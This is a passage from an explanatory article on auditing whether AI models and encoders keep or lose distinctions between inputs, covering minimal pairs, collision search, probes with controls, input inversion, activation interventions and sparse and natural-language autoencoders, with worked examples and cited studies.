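4. For the pairs that fail, test whether the two representations differ and whether the difference is readable.
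5. Test use. Change the distinction inside the representation and check whether the output follows.

If a system's answers reliably change as they should, the distinction must have been preserved at every stage before the output, so the last two steps are necessary only when the answers don't change correctly.

### An audit worked by hand

Imagine a company that refunds customers who cancel before their trial ends. One language model condenses each customer's email into a one-line ticket, and a second model decides from the ticket whether to give a refund. The task requires distinguishing customers who cancelled before the trial ended from those who cancelled after.

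The auditor takes 50 emails and writes a second version of each, changing only the timing. In 44 of them, the auditor replaces "before" with "after". The other six give dates, so the auditor changes the cancellation date.

Suppose the system approves all 100 refunds. It gets half of the emails right but never both emails in a pair. If 95% of the customers who write in did cancel in time, its accuracy in daily use is 95%, which may be why nobody noticed the problem.

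To rule out bad luck, let p be the true rate at which such pairs change the system's answer. The probability that 50 pairs in a row leave it unchanged is (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If none of the 50 pairs changed the answer, the true rate of changed answers is below about 6% with 95% confidence. With no changed answers, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. Ten unchanged pairs would only show that the rate is below 26%, while 300 would lower the limit to 1%. If 2 of the 50 pairs had changed the answer, the limit would be about 12%. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and resemble the emails the company receives. Fifty copies of one sentence with different names provide little more evidence than one pair.

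The auditor then reads the tickets:

| Pairs | What the tickets contain | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | "Cancelled trial, wants refund" for both emails | Merged by the first model |
| 6 | The date of cancellation and the last day of the trial | Kept, but unused by the second model |

Finally, the auditor adds "cancelled before the trial ended" or "cancelled after the trial ended" to each ticket by hand. If the decisions are now right for 48 of the 50 pairs, the second model can apply the rule, and the company should make the first model record the timing in plain words. If the decisions still don't change, better tickets alone won't solve the problem.

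This audit was easy because the representation was a line of text. When it is a vector, the last two steps need special tools.

### What users can test from outside

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a model only through its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines its internal computations. Users of a commercial assistant can normally run only behavioural tests.

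Minimal pairs can be written from scratch or made from an existing test. In a contrast set, someone who knows the task slightly edits each test item so that the right answer changes. The edited items expose shortcuts. A system that has learned to approve refunds whenever the email mentions a trial may do well on the original items but will fail the edited ones.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the system registered the distinction, because it might have reacted to the wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrases and small rearrangements can substantially alter a model's behaviour even when the intended meaning stays the same. An audit therefore also needs rewordings that should leave the answer unchanged, such as replacing "before the trial ended" with "while the trial was still running". If 30 of 50 minimal pairs change the answer but so do 28 of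 50 rewordings, the system is probably reacting mostly to wording. Running identical inputs several times shows how much of the variation is random.

The pairs can be faulty. An edit may make a text implausible enough that a system could reasonably treat it as a slip, as in "I cancelled after the trial ended, so I'm within the rules". The right answer may also be disputable, as it was for many of the word senses in WordNet, so a second person should answer the pairs without seeing the answer key.

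When a model gives the same answer to two different inputs, outside tests can't show whether it represents them identically, represents them only slightly differently, or represents the difference but doesn't use it. Asking the model whether it noticed the difference doesn't resolve this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a model's report about itself is more behaviour and doesn't prove that the model has access to its internal states.

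### Searching for collisions with a second encoder

Minimal pairs require someone to think of the distinction first. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built MultiMon, a program that finds candidates automatically by searching for inputs that one encoder represents in nearly the same way and another represents differently. They applied it to CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to process prompts.

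MultiMon compares every pair of captions in a collection, once with CLIP and once with DistilRoBERTa, an encoder trained only on text. It keeps the 150 pairs that are most similar under CLIP from those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 under DistilRoBERTa. A language model then looks for patterns in these pairs, such as "a few" against "many", and writes new pairs for each pattern. The search takes little compute because it doesn't generate any pictures. The later search for CLIP-blind pairs applied the same idea to photographs.

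With GPT-4 as the language model, MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation, number, spatial relations and who does what to whom. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. Language models prompted to predict CLIP's failures without the pairs produced only 2 of the 14, so most of the patterns came from the search.

Similar codes don't always cause errors, so Tong and colleagues had image generators draw 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 pairs from a version of the program that started from random captions. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which version had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others.

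At a similarity of around 0.88, about a third of the pairs produced no wrong picture, so the image generators could apparently still use the small differences between the codes in each pair. The second encoder may also separate inputs that don't need to be separated for the task. For example, the same photograph could illustrate both "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion", even though they differ in meaning.

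The search also misses any distinction that both encoders blur. Such shared gaps seem to be common. The researchers took 27 prompts from the figures in their paper and gave them to DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, two image generators that don't rely on CLIP in the same way. About 70% of the prompts failed in each, although prompts chosen as illustrations are probably more striking than average. Repeating the search with several quite different encoders can reduce this problem.

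### Probes and their controls

Someone with access to a model's representations can start by comparing those of the two inputs in a minimal pair. If they are identical, the model has merged the inputs and no probe can tell them apart. If they differ, a probe can test whether the difference encodes the distinction.

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information usable by that kind of probe, in Xu and colleagues' sense of "usable". If a linear probe fails, a larger network might still be able to read the distinction. But a larger probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe can learn much of the task itself.

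*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that found this problem in its own probes. The probes used BERT's vectors for two words to judge whether one names a kind of the other, as a robin is a kind of bird. They were right more than 90% of the time when one of the two words had appeared in the probes' training data. When both words were new, accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance. The probes had apparently learned facts about particular words rather than how BERT encodes the relation.

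Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure how well a probe can do by memorising. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. If a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs 95% of the time but also gets 90% of the random labels right, the 95% is weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar. A simpler probe that scores 93% on the real task and 55% on the control gives better evidence.

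A probe can also read a different property that correlates with the labels, and control tasks don't detect this. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied models that write with a retrieved document in their context. If the document was also in the training data, the model might be reciting it from memory, and the text could look the same either way. The researchers gave nine models Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which they treated as training data, and passages from after February 2018, which they treated as new. Standard measures based on token probabilities hardly separated the two groups (AUROC 0.55 to 0.60). A classifier that compared hidden states with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95.

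When Yu and colleagues shuffled the labels, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the classifier had found a real difference between the groups, but not which one. All nine models date from 2024, so they had probably trained on Wikipedia text from after 2018 too. The classifier may have detected the age of the passages, since shuffling the labels would also destroy that pattern. The method also collapsed on another benchmark built from Wikipedia. A useful control would be a classifier that receives only the words of each passage, because if it matched the original classifier, the hidden states would add nothing.

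Even a clean result shows only that a distinction can be read from a model's representations. The inductive bias probe used on the Othello models tests whether a model uses that distinction.

### Reconstructing the input

An inverter tries to reconstruct the whole input from its representation, so it can reveal losses that nobody thought to probe for. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Their program guesses a text, then repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess. So when a search ranks a document too low, the document's embedding may still encode nearly every word. SIPIT similarly reconstructs the input from hidden states if it has the states at every position.

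Output probabilities can also reveal a prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the way a model computes them. The score of token i is the inner product of the final hidden state h and a fixed vector wᵢ. Turning scores into probabilities subtracts the same constant from every log-score, and the constant cancels when one takes a difference:

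log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each difference gives one linear equation for the entries of h. If h has 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent equations determine it. An outsider who doesn't know the vectors wᵢ can't solve for h, but the differences contain the same information in another form.

Nazir and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a language model's prompt from its next-token probabilities. On prompts similar to its training data, the network recovered 24% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts exactly from the probabilities for one token, and a version that used 64 tokens recovered 51%. More tokens probably help because Llama 2 Chat can draw on the prompt again at every step and may use some details only later. A distinction missing from the first token's probabilities can therefore still affect the rest of the answer.

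Recovery also depends on the inverter. The same 64-token version recovered 60% of coding prompts but only 13% of prompts from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, though the target model was the same. A failed inversion is therefore only weak evidence that information is gone. A success can also mislead, because an inverter trained on two million instructions can fill in likely words without recovering them from the target model. Running the inverter on both members of a minimal pair helps expose this. If it outputs "before" for both emails, its correct output for one of them is not evidence that the distinction survived.

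Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, use Fano's inequality to turn recovery rates into bits. If a decoder recovers a share P of the tokens and the vocabulary has V tokens, the representation contains on average at least

P · log₂(V − 1) − h(P)

bits about each token, where h(P) is the uncertainty of an event with probability P, as before. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a recovery rate of 80%, this is about 11.3 of a possible 15 bits. The formula assumes that all tokens are equally common. In real text, a decoder can get many frequent words right by guessing, so the true amount may be lower.

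The researchers report that in models that predict the next token, recovery improves from layer to layer and then declines near the end, which they call "forgetting". Their theory covers the best possible decoder, but their experiments used a linear one, so the decline may mean that late layers keep the tokens in a form a linear decoder can't recover. This would fit the injectivity theorem, and it makes sense for layers that have to prepare the next token.

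### Removing or swapping a property

To show that a model uses a distinction, a designer has to change that distinction inside the model and observe the output. The designer can remove a property by subtracting the direction that a probe reads, or strengthen it by adding more of that direction. The designer can also swap in the hidden state from the other member of a minimal pair, as Zhou and colleagues did with the two-legged and three-legged ostriches.

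A property that a probe can read from a model's hidden state often has no measurable effect on the model's answers. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six models from the open Pythia family at eight points during their training. A linear probe could read the target property almost perfectly in all 48 combinations of model and training stage. But in 43 of them, adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no more effect on the answers than adding a random direction of the same size. In four others, it made the answers worse.

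The probes already succeeded after 1,000 training steps, when the largest model's answer scores were barely better than chance. The wording of the prompt may have made the property obvious, and a network early in training can pass such information along without using it. The models might also use the property in a way this test missed, since Xun changed only one direction at one place in the network. He acknowledges that the result doesn't show that steering is impossible.

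An intervention can have little effect because the same information is available elsewhere in the model. When Yu and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last position, their classifier's score changed by less than 0.01. They attribute this to later layers recovering the information from other positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding noise to one layer lowered the score by 0.001, and adding noise to a block of seven layers lowered it by 0.021. These scores measure what the classifier could detect, so they don't show what information the model used to write its answers.

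*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also warns that an intervention may be too strong and cause general damage instead of hiding one property. Noise in the first few layers lowered the score of Yu and colleagues' classifier by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models they tested, probably because all later layers depend on them. A designer should therefore check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

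Even a successful swap shows only that the model distinguishes the values tested. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that features for grammatical gender and number play a causal role in a model's processing, but notes that the method doesn't reveal the complete mechanism. Arabic, for example, has a form for exactly two as well as a singular and a plural. Swapping singular for plural could work perfectly in a model that can't tell the form for two from the plural.

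### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Interpretability tools turn thousands of numbers into something a person can read, so they coarse-grain as well. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known example. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, they rest on the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its hidden state has numbers, so the features have to overlap. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each hidden state h from a few of them:

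ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are mostly zero. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where λ sets the penalty for using many directions. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts in which it is strong.

This description leaves out anything in h that ĥ fails to reproduce. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark call this missing part "dark matter" in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They could predict about half of it with a linear function of the hidden state, so it isn't just random noise. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same texts as smaller ones.

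An autoencoder's training loss measures how large an error is, regardless of whether the error matters. If the difference between "before" and "after" accounts for 0.1% of the variation among hidden states, the autoencoder can drop it with almost no increase in loss, even though it determines who gets a refund.

The penalty on active directions causes a second problem, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named feature absorption. Suppose one direction stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The autoencoder would need both to describe "short", but it can use only the second if it builds the first letter into that direction. The "starts with S" direction then stays at zero for this word, and an auditor who relies on it would wrongly conclude that the model has lost the word's first letter.

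In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and plain probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the full hidden state were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. Probes limited to one autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

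An auditor who has labelled examples of a distinction should start with a plain probe. Sparse autoencoders can still suggest distinctions that nobody has listed, but a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the distinction.

### Hidden states described in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes hidden states in sentences. The tool consists of two copies of a model trained together. One, the verbalizer, writes a description of a hidden state, and the other, the reconstructor, computes a hidden state from the description alone. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows in advance what a hidden state encodes. Training instead rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

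The trained systems reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance in hidden states. Editing their descriptions can change what a model writes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's state. In about half of the attempts, the model no longer ended the next line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

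But the descriptions also contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the descriptions produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some unsupported claims may still be accurate, because a model can infer things that its input doesn't state. Despite the high rate of unsupported or contradicted claims, a language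 model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

They also used minimal pairs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only a loan and a book fits both texts, so it doesn't help a judge work out who lent the book. The researchers compared the probability a judge gave to the right answer after reading the matching description with the probability it gave after reading the description of the other text. Early in training, the matching description typically made the right answer two to three times as likely. After a few hundred updates, it made the right answer three to eleven times as likely. The descriptions therefore convey specifics as well as topics, and training improves this even though false claims also become more common.

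Lek and colleagues prove that the training reward has a blind spot too. For example, a hidden state might be equally likely to point north, south, east or west, always with length 1. A description that narrows it down to "east or west" supplies one bit of information. But moving a guess closer to east moves it farther from west, and for any guess of length 1, the average squared distance to the hidden state is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for supplying that bit.

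Their remedy also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state. If the noisy copy could be either north or east, the description "east or west" shows that it is east, so the description now earns a reward. In three models, this version kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and, as a separate extension, let the tool draw on several layers and positions. They found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

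A description can therefore suggest a distinction worth testing, but it can't show on its own whether the model has kept or erased that distinction. The table lists what each method can contribute to an audit.

| Method | Access needed | Kind of blind spot it detects | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs and contrast sets | Inputs and outputs | Any kind, without showing which | The edit makes the text implausible, or the right answer is open to dispute |
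| Rewordings | Inputs and outputs | None directly; they show whether changed answers reflect meaning or wording | The rewording slightly changes the meaning |
| Direct comparison of two codes | The representation | Merged inputs | The original is still available to a later step |
| Collision search | Two encoders and a collection of inputs | Merged or barely separated inputs | The second encoder separates inputs that the task can treat alike |
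| Probe with controls | Hidden states and labelled examples | Unused distinctions | The probe memorises labels or reads a related property |
| Inversion | Embeddings, hidden states or token probabilities | Merged or barely separated inputs | The inverter is too weak to recover what is there |
| Removing or swapping a property | Ability to change hidden states | Unused distinctions | The model uses a copy of the information elsewhere |
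| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states and a trained autoencoder | Candidates for unused distinctions | Another feature has absorbed the one that seems to be missing |
| Description in words | Hidden states and a trained verbalizer | Candidates for unused distinctions | The description contains invented details |
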